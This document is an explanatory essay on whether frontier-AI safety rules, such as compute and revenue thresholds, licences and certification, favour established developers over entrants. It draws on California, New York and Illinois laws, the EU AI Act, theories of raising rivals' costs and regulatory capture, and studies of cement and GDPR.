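# Can AI safety requirements be drafted so that only incumbents can comply?

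## What it means for a safety rule to favour established firms

A safety rule favours established firms when companies already in a market can meet it and newcomers cannot, or can do so only at much greater cost or after a long wait. The problem is an old one in regulated industries. It now arises in artificial intelligence, where lawmakers in the United States and Europe are writing rules for the developers of the most capable models. A firm already established when a rule takes effect is an incumbent, and a firm that is trying to enter the market, or has only just done so, is an entrant. A rule can separate the two without naming anybody, as this invented licensing clause does:

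> No person may release a model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary shall grant a licence only to an applicant that had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, has served such a model to at least 50 million users in the United States for two years, and holds a current safety certificate from an evaluator on the Secretary's list.

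Suppose that three companies meet all of these conditions on the day the clause takes effect. The wording is general and anyone may apply, but a fourth company cannot get a licence until it has served such a model to the American public, and it cannot release one without a licence. The three companies have their record only because they released their models before a licence was required. However careful the fourth company is, it can qualify only by buying one of them.

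The figure of 10^26 refers to training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Each calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,170 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. People often confuse the legal figure, which is a total, with the operations per second (often abbreviated FLOPS) that hardware makers use to rate their chips. Lawmakers use training compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points to the link between compute and benchmark scores. Developers can also estimate training compute before the model exists, when there is nothing yet to test.

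### Who bears a duty and who may act

The first sentence of the invented clause contains a coverage rule, a provision that determines which firms or models must bear a duty. A company whose model falls below 10^26 operations needs no licence and can ignore the rest of the clause. The second sentence sets eligibility criteria, the conditions a firm must meet before it may develop, release or sell a model.

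The same revenue threshold can spare small firms or shut them out, depending on how a rule uses it. California's law on frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) places its strictest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains a very large model therefore avoids the heaviest paperwork, while its bigger rivals do not. Under the invented clause, which makes the same figure a condition of release, the start-up may not release its model at all. Raising the figure to $1 billion would make the California rule gentler on smaller developers and the invented clause harsher.

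Drafters of coverage rules often use size in this way on purpose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, grouped developers into tiers in its July 2026 version (its sponsor has since revised it). According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every developer of a frontier model would have had to publish a report on each new model, but only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending would have had to submit to continuous outside assessment. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that the bill was aimed at "the handful of companies" at the frontier and not at start-ups. An earlier federal draft went further in sparing small firms, since a company needed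 gross revenue of more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer at all, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A law that singles out a handful of companies may therefore help their smaller competitors, whereas the invented clause singles out a handful and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

The argument for using training compute to decide which developers a safety rule covers does not justify using it to decide who is eligible for a licence. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage, so it makes sense to put duties on developers above some threshold. But having trained such a model does not show that a company will take better care of the next one. A licence open only to firms that have already trained a model using 10^26 operations would make building one potentially dangerous model a condition for building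 another.

Some provisions fall between the two categories. Illinois forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). This is written as an eligibility criterion, but any company can satisfy it by filing the document, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. An ordinary duty can also work like an eligibility criterion. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer in the top tier that failed to retain an outside assessor would have risked a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If no assessor agreed to take the company on, the duty would in effect have become a condition of staying in business, although companies with $10 billion to spend on AI would probably find one. It is more useful to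 look at what happens to a firm that cannot comply than at the provision's wording, because a provision that forces the firm to stop restricts who may act.

### Degrees of exclusion

Criteria that keep firms out vary in severity, and the most severe are impossible to meet. A criterion is impossible for an entrant if it depends on a fact the entrant cannot bring about, either because that fact lies in the past or because someone else controls it. The invented clause's requirement of two years of service is an example.

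A criterion may instead be possible to meet but disproportionately expensive for smaller firms. Suppose the safety certificate costs $2 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends a hundredth of one per cent of it on the certificate, while a company with revenue of $10 million spends a fifth. The rule looks neutral because both companies can get the certificate at the same price. Expensive duties can drive firms out in the same way, since the burden is greatest for the firm with the fewest sales to spread the cost over. This is the main reason for including revenue thresholds in coverage rules.

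A rule can also favour established firms by delaying their competitors. If the invented clause also counted service with smaller models, which need no licence, towards the two years, the fourth company could qualify. But it would first have to attract 50 million people to a weaker product, and for those two years the three licensed companies would sell the stronger one without competition from it. Developers replace their best models within months, so a firm that waits two years enters the market several generations later.

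Small details of drafting and administration can determine whether a criterion merely costs a new firm money, delays it, or shuts it out. A required certificate causes delay if the officially listed evaluators have a long queue, and it becomes impossible for a new firm to get if they accept only clients with a deployment history. A list of "good" and "bad" criteria would therefore be of little use. Someone has to take an imaginary applicant through the procedure step by step and see where it gets stuck.

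### Effect and intent

The motives behind a safety rule are best kept separate from its effects. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful frontier models, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI might have sincerely thought licensing necessary, and licensing might also have protected it from competition. Neither possibility would show whether a particular licence condition was sensible.

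A company's commercial interest does not reliably show whether it wants a strict rule or a loose one. An established company may want a strict rule that its rivals cannot meet, or a loose one that does not constrain it. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complained that the draft was too weak and wrote that it "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out". To tell which kind of rule a given text contains, a reader still has to work through the criteria.

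Drafters' intentions, good or bad, don't determine whether a safety rule favours established firms. The Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold, which was meant for a few systems, in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are projections of models, not companies, and large developers may account for a large share of them. Still, a fixed threshold in a coverage rule will tend to bring in firms its drafters never had in mind, while the same threshold in a licence condition would let more firms through each year.

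Evidence of intent has some use. If an incumbent supplied the wording of a criterion, that is a good reason to examine the criterion closely, and some legal tests give motive limited weight. But an entrant that cannot get a licence is shut out whether the drafter meant to exclude it or was careless.

### More exclusion than safety requires

A safety rule can justifiably exclude companies that are unable to protect a dangerous model from theft. If only three companies in the world could protect one, a rule that only those three could meet would be justified. A rule entrenches incumbents when it excludes more firms than its safety purpose requires, which shields incumbents from competition unnecessarily.

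Answering this requires first stating the harm that the criterion should prevent, and then identifying the firms that fail the criterion. If some of those firms could give the same assurance another way, the rule excludes them without a safety reason. The conditions in the invented clause give different results under this test, and they represent the three types that cover most real criteria.

Scale criteria measure the size of a training run or a company by compute, revenue, spending, or the chips a company controls. Chips would be an especially selective measure. Computing capacity is critical at every stage, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Epoch's estimates of who uses it cover just five leading developers. The most likely safety purpose of the $500 million revenue condition is to ensure that a company can pay for harm it causes and staff a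 proper safety team. Revenue is a poor measure of either, because a young company may have billions from investors but hardly any sales, and it could offer insurance or a bond. The condition excludes such a company for no safety reason.

A deployment track record is a firm's history of operating models in real use, offered as evidence of safety. Requiring one has a serious purpose, because some faults appear only when millions of people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. But the incumbent's next model is also new, and the firm's record concerns an older one. An entrant could instead offer a gradual release under close monitoring. Whether that gives equal assurance is a question of evidence, but the invented clause does not allow it to be considered.

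Certification means that someone outside the company vouches for its model or practices, often after a third-party audit. Of the three, it has the clearest link to safety, because the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Any firm can in principle obtain a certificate, but most of the trouble comes from who is on the list of evaluators, what they charge, and how long they take.

The size of a possible accident can justify a strict rule, even one that shuts out a few blameless firms, when the rule's criterion tracks danger and the doubt is about how strict to make it. The state laws define a catastrophic risk in terms of death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A legislature may reasonably err on the strict side to prevent losses of that size. This justification is much weaker when the criterion tracks something else.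 A revenue floor, for example, is not evidence of careful engineering, however large the possible accident. A harder case is a firm that offers an unfamiliar kind of assurance, which may or may not be as good as the usual kind. The result will then often depend on whether the applicant has to prove that it is as good or the regulator has to prove that it isn't.

### Where such rules exist

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can rebut the presumption. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the think tank AEI. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above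 $500 million. New York adopted much of California's approach in amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) from the law firm Cooley. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits from 2028. The White House has an accord with leading developers, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Six companies have agreed under it to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Congress has passed no frontier law, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals as of 4 December. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would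 require models to meet government standards. Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring official approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

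## How compliance costs and delay protect firms already in the market

Any company that can pay for the work can meet most of the duties in the state laws on frontier models. But the cost of the work and the time it takes can still determine which companies enter the market, and can give large companies a reason to support a rule that burdens them.

### Fixed, sunk and variable costs

A variable cost rises with the amount a firm sells. For example, a developer that must review suspicious conversations needs more reviewers as it gains users. A fixed cost stays the same however much the firm sells. The fee for a yearly audit is roughly fixed. A cost is sunk if the firm cannot get the money back when it leaves the market. The cost of servers for safety testing is only partly sunk because the firm can resell them, but it cannot resell a safety certificate.

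Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. If both had an operating margin of 15 per cent before the rule, the large developer's margin falls to 14.8 per cent and the small one's to minus 5 per cent. A rule that cost each developer 2 per cent of revenue would instead reduce both margins to 13 per cent.

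The two companies will therefore disagree about which rule is cheaper. The large one pays $20 million under the fixed cost and $200 million under the variable one, while the small one pays $20 million and $2 million. A legislator who asks the industry for the least burdensome rule will get different answers from large and small companies.

A start-up with rich backers can pay the $20 million out of capital for a while. But the investors will want that money back, so the cost still affects whether they fund the company.

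An AI safety rule with a fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the smaller ones might be unable to comply.

### Estimates for AI companies

Companies seldom publish what they spend on compliance. Accounting standards don't require them to report it separately when the amount is not material, as Wu and Liu (2023) point out in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, so it can be recorded under research or administration. Most estimates therefore come from governments proposing a rule or from companies that have to obey one.

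A 2021 study for the European Commission, which was then preparing the AI Act, estimated that an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year in compliance, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. Wu and Liu, executives of PerceptIn, a start-up that operates small self-driving vehicles, think this is much too low. By their own figures, compliance costs average $344,000 for each deployment, against about $150,000 for research and development. In one European city, officials asked the company for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the process, but it took 400 days and cost $200,000 because every answer led to another round of questions.

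Neither estimate is of much use for judging frontier models. PerceptIn's figures come from its own executives, who count a marketing campaign in Japan as a compliance cost because it helped to win over the authorities. The company's vehicles also run on public streets, where officials have reasons for caution that don't apply to a chatbot. Both estimates are older than the American laws on frontier models and concern products that cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does.

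Wu and Liu also simulate a rise in fixed compliance costs for a start-up with revenue of $2 million and a larger company with revenue of $20 million, each of which starts with costs of $200,000. If those costs triple, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent, and the larger company's from 22 per cent to 20 per cent. The inputs are assumptions, but any fixed cost increase of that size would reduce the smaller company's margin more. As a remedy, Wu and Liu want one standard set of rules and an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Much of PerceptIn's expense came from not knowing what officials would ask for next, and a clear rule might have cost it less than having none.

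### The decision to enter

A company that is considering a new market will go ahead if this sum is positive:

expected profit − compliance cost − cost of delay

Expected profit here means what the company expects to earn after paying to build and run its product, but before any costs the rule imposes. Suppose a start-up expects its model to earn $60 million in its first year on sale, $30 million in the second and $10 million in the third, for a total of $100 million, after which better models replace it. If the start-up needs a certificate that costs $20 million, it still expects to make $80 million, so it enters.

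If the certificate takes a year to arrive and the model goes out of date in the meantime, the start-up loses the $60 million it would have earned in the first year, which leaves $20 million. If it also has to pay its engineers $25 million while it waits, it expects to lose $5 million and stays out of the market. The full burden is $105 million, but a regulator who counted only the price of the certificate would put it at $20 million.

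Uncertainty about approval discourages entry further. If the regulator rejects half of all applicants, the start-up pays $20 million either way for an even chance of earning $40 million in the two years that remain. Even ignoring the engineers' pay, it would only break even on average, and any lower chance of approval would keep it out.

An established company in the same queue loses less because it keeps selling its previous model while the new one waits. If the queue also delays its competitors, the previous model stays competitive for longer. The established company may also have paid for its certificate years ago, or never have needed one. It will stay in business as long as each year's sales cover that year's costs, whereas a newcomer will enter only if it also expects to recover the cost of certification.

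The rule can also raise an entrant's expected profit. If the certificate keeps three other start-ups out, the one that gets in will have fewer competitors and can charge more. Some companies will pay a high cost of entry because others won't, so the number of entrants falls by less than it would if the rule only raised costs.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from an increase in its competitors' costs even if none of them closes. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains market power by deliberately making its competitors' operations more expensive instead of improving its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out the idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. A large firm that sells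 at a loss loses money faster than its smaller victim and may never recover it, whereas raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

It is more puzzling when a firm supports a rule that is expensive for it. Suppose one large developer sells 10 million subscriptions a year at $200 each, at an average cost of $150, for a profit of $500 million. Several small developers sell a similar service at the same price. A new safety rule raises the large developer's average cost by $5 and a small developer's cost for each additional subscription by $12.

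The small developers sell fewer subscriptions because some are no longer profitable at $200. Their former customers turn to the large developer, which can now raise its price and still sell 10 million subscriptions. If the small developers can easily expand or shrink without much change in their cost per subscription, the price rises by the full $12. After spending $50 million a year on compliance, the large developer then makes $57 on each subscription instead of $50, or $570 million in all, which is $70 million more than before.

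In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, for a large firm to gain from a rule, the rule must raise the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost at constant output. This is more likely when customers have few alternatives. If many subscribers would cancel rather than pay more, the price might rise by only $4, and the large developer's profit would fall to $490 million. A rival not covered by the law, such as a foreign developer whose model anyone can download, would also limit the price.

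A flat fee doesn't change what a small developer spends to provide one more subscription, so a developer that stays in business has no reason to sell less. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough increase in average costs will drive some small firms out and keep others from entering. The fixed costs of an AI safety law would mostly work this way, by reducing the number of competitors.

The theory shows that raising rivals' costs can work as a strategy, but not that any particular rule is an example of it. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that the strategy could raise or lower prices, rivals' profits and total welfare. Prices can fall if the higher costs leave rivals more responsive to price, which makes it riskier for the large firm to charge more. Total welfare can rise if customers move from an inefficient firm to an efficient one. Scheffman and Higgins,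 in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, add that the theory gives little guidance on how to tell an attack on rivals' costs from ordinary hard competition.

Scheffman recalls a case from his time at the FTC that shows why his theory should be applied with care. The agency suspected the big oil companies of buying too much crude oil, which would raise its price and squeeze independent petrol sellers. The companies' lawyers replied that their clients would never raise their own costs. Scheffman's theory showed that they might, but the facts did not fit. The independents were gaining market share, partly because the big companies were selling them more petrol.

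The AI industry does not fit Salop and Scheffman's model neatly either. They assume one dominant firm surrounded by small ones, but several large companies compete to build the best AI model. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, cites research showing that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. Each leader has less reason to lobby for a costly rule, because it would share the gain with the others and still have to compete with them on price after the rule had removed the smaller firms.

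### Regulatory capture

A company cannot impose a rule on its competitors by itself, so explaining how it might benefit from one means explaining why lawmakers would cooperate. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in 1971. He concluded that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). This influence over lawmakers and regulators is called regulatory capture.

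A rule that protects existing firms can pass because those firms have more reason to pay attention to it than their customers do. If a rule raises the price of an AI service by $1 a year for 100 million customers and hands the proceeds to five companies, each company gains $20 million a year and will spend a good deal on lobbyists to get the rule. Few customers will write a letter to save a dollar. The start-ups that the rule would keep out may not exist yet, so they have nobody to speak for them.

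Established AI companies also have the advantage of knowing more about their models than lawmakers do. The R Street Institute argues that they can use this knowledge to influence how a law defines its categories, so that the expense falls on other firms. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), published in *AI and Society*, also treats capture as a serious risk for safety rules in particular.

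Stigler's theory does not easily explain why many industries fight their regulators, or why some rules cost every firm in an industry money. Industry influence can also produce weak rules or none, as when a company lobbies to remove a duty that applies to it. A benefit to producers does not prove that they obtained the rule through influence, because a rule can help both the public and the regulated firms. Restaurant inspections, for example, protect diners and also make people more willing to eat out.

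The economist Bruce Yandle explained part of this with his account of "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the United States, Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the ban closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public, and the two groups did not have to like each other or even meet.

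The R Street Institute applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, and accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that fear of AI makes it easier for a politician to support a rule that helps big companies. The institute prefers private governance, in which insurers and competing standards bodies judge developers. Dickinson would rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and thinks that statutes aimed at a new technology usually entrench incumbents.

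Yandle's account explains how a rule can win enough support to pass, but the rule may still be a good one. The fact that bootleggers profited from a ban on Sunday drinking doesn't settle whether the drinking did enough harm to justify the ban. Similar alliances also form against regulation, between companies that want to avoid a duty and people who object to government on principle. The proposed alternatives also have weaknesses. Private standards bodies can shut out newcomers too, and liability works best when the injured can sue and the company can pay, which may not be true after a very large accident.

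### Measured effects in cement and web technology

The 1990 Amendments to the US Clean Air Act are a good test of the theory that compliance costs protect existing firms. They required major polluters to obtain operating permits and entirely new plants to get an extra environmental certification. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) examines the effect on American cement makers. Cement is expensive to transport, so the country is divided into regional markets, each with a handful of producers.

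Companies don't announce what it costs them to enter a market, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour. Using plant records from 1980 to 1998, he modelled each firm's yearly decision to enter, expand or leave, and estimated the entry costs that would explain the decisions in the records. The average was about $183 million before the Amendments and $223 million afterwards, an increase of 22 per cent. Entries fell from 15 before 1990 to four after, and exits fell from 51 to six.

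Ryan next simulated a typical market with two established firms and two possible entrants, first with the old cost of entry and then with the new one. Under the higher cost, the market spent 40 per cent less time with four competitors, and the average price of a ton of cement rose from $66.82 to $68.36. Buyers lost about $63 million over the simulated period, while the larger of the two established firms gained about $33 million, or 6 per cent. When Ryan started the simulation with an empty market, producers lost money overall, because every firm, not just later entrants, had to pay the higher cost to enter.

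Industry sources had put the cost of the new certification at $5 million to $10 million per plant, far less than the increase of roughly $40 million that Ryan estimated. Delay and uncertainty might account for some of the gap. But his estimate has a wide margin of error, and because it compares the years before and after 1990, it may also include the effects of other changes that made entry harder. His estimate of the total loss to buyers and producers, $810 million or more, is also uncertain.

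That total leaves out the value of cleaner air, which was the purpose of the law. This benefit may have been small at first, because regulators took 12 years to settle the limits for the newly covered pollutants. As far as Ryan knew, by 2009 no cement firm had changed its production process because of the Amendments, so new plants were paying for certification while old ones ran much as before. But lower output also reduces pollution, and Ryan thought this might make up for some or all of the loss.

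A study of European privacy law found that it led to the same result in a different way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, limits how companies share personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring visits. They visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing to connect from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. The Marketing Science Institute and a George Mason University programme on privacy economics funded the work.

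One week after enforcement began, sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17 per cent more concentrated. Sites had been more likely to keep the biggest vendors, particularly those belonging to Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where vendor use was still 6 per cent lower and concentration 6.3 per cent higher.

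Websites caused this change by choosing which vendors to drop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because these had better products or seemed to pose less legal risk. An AI law could affect start-ups in the same way without covering them. For example, a hospital worried about its own liability may buy from a famous developer because it assumes the developer has good lawyers.

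Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected sites, and vendor use had been growing for years, so the recovery is hard to interpret. EU regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have realised that nobody was enforcing the rules. The study also measured market shares, not prices. It is good evidence of a sudden shift to large vendors but weaker evidence of lasting harm to competition.

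### When exclusion protects the public

Established companies can gain from a safety rule even when the rule is a good one. A rule that keeps out dangerous companies also leaves fewer competitors, and those that remain will usually profit. If one rule excluded four careless companies out of ten, and another excluded four careful ones with low sales, the market shares and the incumbents' profits could be the same in both cases.

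The size of the harm matters as well as the number of firms. A rule that costs customers $50 million a year in higher prices is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. For a $1 billion accident, it would have to lower the chance by more than 5 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of most rules. The same applies to delay. Three months of testing may cost a start-up a quarter of its first year's sales and still be justified if the tests find dangerous faults often enough, but three months of waiting for the tests to begin costs just as much without uncovering any faults.

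Even a rule that passes this calculation may exclude more companies than it needs to. If an evaluator could run the same tests for $2 million instead of $20 million, the extra $18 million protects only incumbents. In the cement industry, the certification requirement applied to new plants, although nothing suggests that they pollute more than old ones. A regulator who wanted cleaner air could have started with existing plants.

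The hardest fact to establish is what the excluded companies would have done, because nobody can inspect the safety record of a model that was never released. Regulators can sometimes look at how an excluded company behaves in a country without the rule, or compare applicants that barely passed with those that barely failed.

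## Compute and revenue thresholds

Frontier model laws cover developers based on the compute used to develop a model, the developer's revenue, or both. Whether a threshold protects or hurts entrants depends largely on which measures the law combines.

### The thresholds in the statutes

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any kind of business counts.

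Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A model card, which developers usually publish with a model anyway, is enough if it contains the same information. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and normally report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

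New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, covering models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models made by distillation, which is training a small, capable model on the output of a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large once it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, as JD Supra explains, though accredited universities doing academic research were exempt.

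Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and those changes became law the following March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. The amendments replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

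Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It keeps California's revenue threshold (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the definitions in the three state laws are nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard.

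The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", the criterion for systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and, unless it rebuts the presumption, must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category.

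Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would then take 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million, and one of 10^26 would cost about $56 million. Leading models now use around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, which would cost about $560 million. Actual spending is higher, since developers also pay for staff, experiments and failed runs, and chips rarely work at full speed. Even so, many start-ups with venture capital could afford to cross the European threshold, and some could afford to cross the American one.

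### Which firms the thresholds spare

Four hypothetical developers illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. A small start-up has revenue of $40 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. A well-funded laboratory with the same revenue spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI research in a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A retailer with revenue of $20 billion, almost none of it from AI, spends $300 million on AI research and trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A market leader has $20 billion in AI revenue and trains a model with 10^27 operations. The results below assume the same chip price of $2 an hour.

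| Developer | California, New York and Illinois now | New York before the amendments | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | No duties | No duties | Full duties unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Well-funded laboratory | Light duties | Full duties | Full duties unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Retailer | Full duties | No duties | Full duties unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Market leader | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties unless it rebuts the presumption |

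The state laws spare small start-ups the expensive duties, as their drafters intended. SB 53 includes a finding that legislation should follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The expensive duties apply only to companies that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds.

The well-funded laboratory has a more powerful model than the retailer but lighter duties, because it has few customers. That helps entrants but somewhat weakens safety, since a model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on its maker's sales. The California legislature recognised part of this problem when it found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

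A revenue test can burden some entrants too, as the retailer example shows. Companies from other industries are among the few that can afford to challenge the leading AI developers, and the state laws impose the full duties on them from their first frontier model. This is unlikely to stop a retailer with $20 billion in revenue, but it might deter one with $600 million.

A fixed fine also takes a larger share of revenue from a smaller company. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold and 0.005 per cent for the market leader. Anthropic proposed penalties tied to a company's global revenue in its June 2026 policy framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such penalties would take the same share from both.

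CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. SB 53 notes that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The established companies therefore had much of the required work done before the law passed, whereas a company that crosses $500 million in revenue in 2029 may have to start from nothing.

### The cost of crossing a threshold

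A threshold creates a cliff if a firm that grows slightly past it takes on a large new cost. Suppose the full duties apply above $500 million in revenue and cost $15 million a year more than the light ones, and a frontier developer earns an operating margin of 15 per cent before that extra cost. With revenue of $500 million, it makes $75 million. If revenue rises to $510 million, its profit falls to $61.5 million, and it doesn't make $75 million again until revenue reaches $600 million.

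A company in that position can postpone a contract until January to keep its revenue for the year below the threshold, or it can sell itself to a larger developer. A buyer that already has a framework, a safety team and an auditor would not have to pay most of the $15 million again, so the company is worth more to an incumbent than to its founders. A threshold meant to protect small firms can therefore encourage medium-sized ones to sell to their biggest competitors.

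The revenue cliff is a bigger problem for a firm with a steady, specialised business than for the next fast-growing rival to OpenAI. A company whose revenue doubles every year gets from $500 million to $600 million in about three months and would be foolish to slow down. One that grows by 10 per cent a year needs almost two years.

Illinois gives developers that cross its size threshold later less time to prepare for audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty to hire an outside auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Companies already above the threshold when the governor signed the law had almost 18 months to prepare. A company that crosses it in 2030 will have 90 days, although it can track its revenue and start early.

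A small developer that crosses the compute threshold in the American states only has to add a few facts to its model card and report incidents. In Europe it would take on the full duties. It could avoid the presumption by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, which would reduce the model's performance very little and would not make it safer.

### Fixed numbers and growing training runs

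A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year, partly because computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation falls by 30 per cent a year, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $56 million today will cost $19 million in three years. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the lower European threshold. It expects the number of notable models above 10^26 operations to grow several-fold between 2027 and 2030.

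The legal effect of crossing a compute threshold depends on whether the law also has a revenue test. In California, a growing number of start-ups will have to publish a short report, but the full duties will still fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million. At 3 per cent annual inflation, that $500 million will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Europe has no revenue test, so every new entrant whose model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has the full duties from the start unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise.

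New York's original test would have adjusted automatically as computing became cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If prices fell by 30 per cent a year, it would buy 5.2 × 10^26 after three years. But outsiders can't easily check what a training run cost, particularly if the developer owns its chips and has to decide how much to count for each hour of use.

A fixed threshold can also leave out models that ought to be covered. LawAI, a legal think tank, made this point in comments on the draft report of the expert group whose recommendations informed SB 53. Better algorithms, distillation, and using more computing power when a model answers questions could all make a model below the threshold dangerous, while lawmakers may become confident that some models above it are harmless. A threshold can have both problems at once, so raising or lowering it would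 correct one and worsen the other.

LawAI argued that a law needs a way to update its thresholds, and predicted that lawmakers would leave one out unless somebody championed it. SB 53 contains a weak one. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which is free to ignore them. The AI Act lets the Commission change the European threshold itself.

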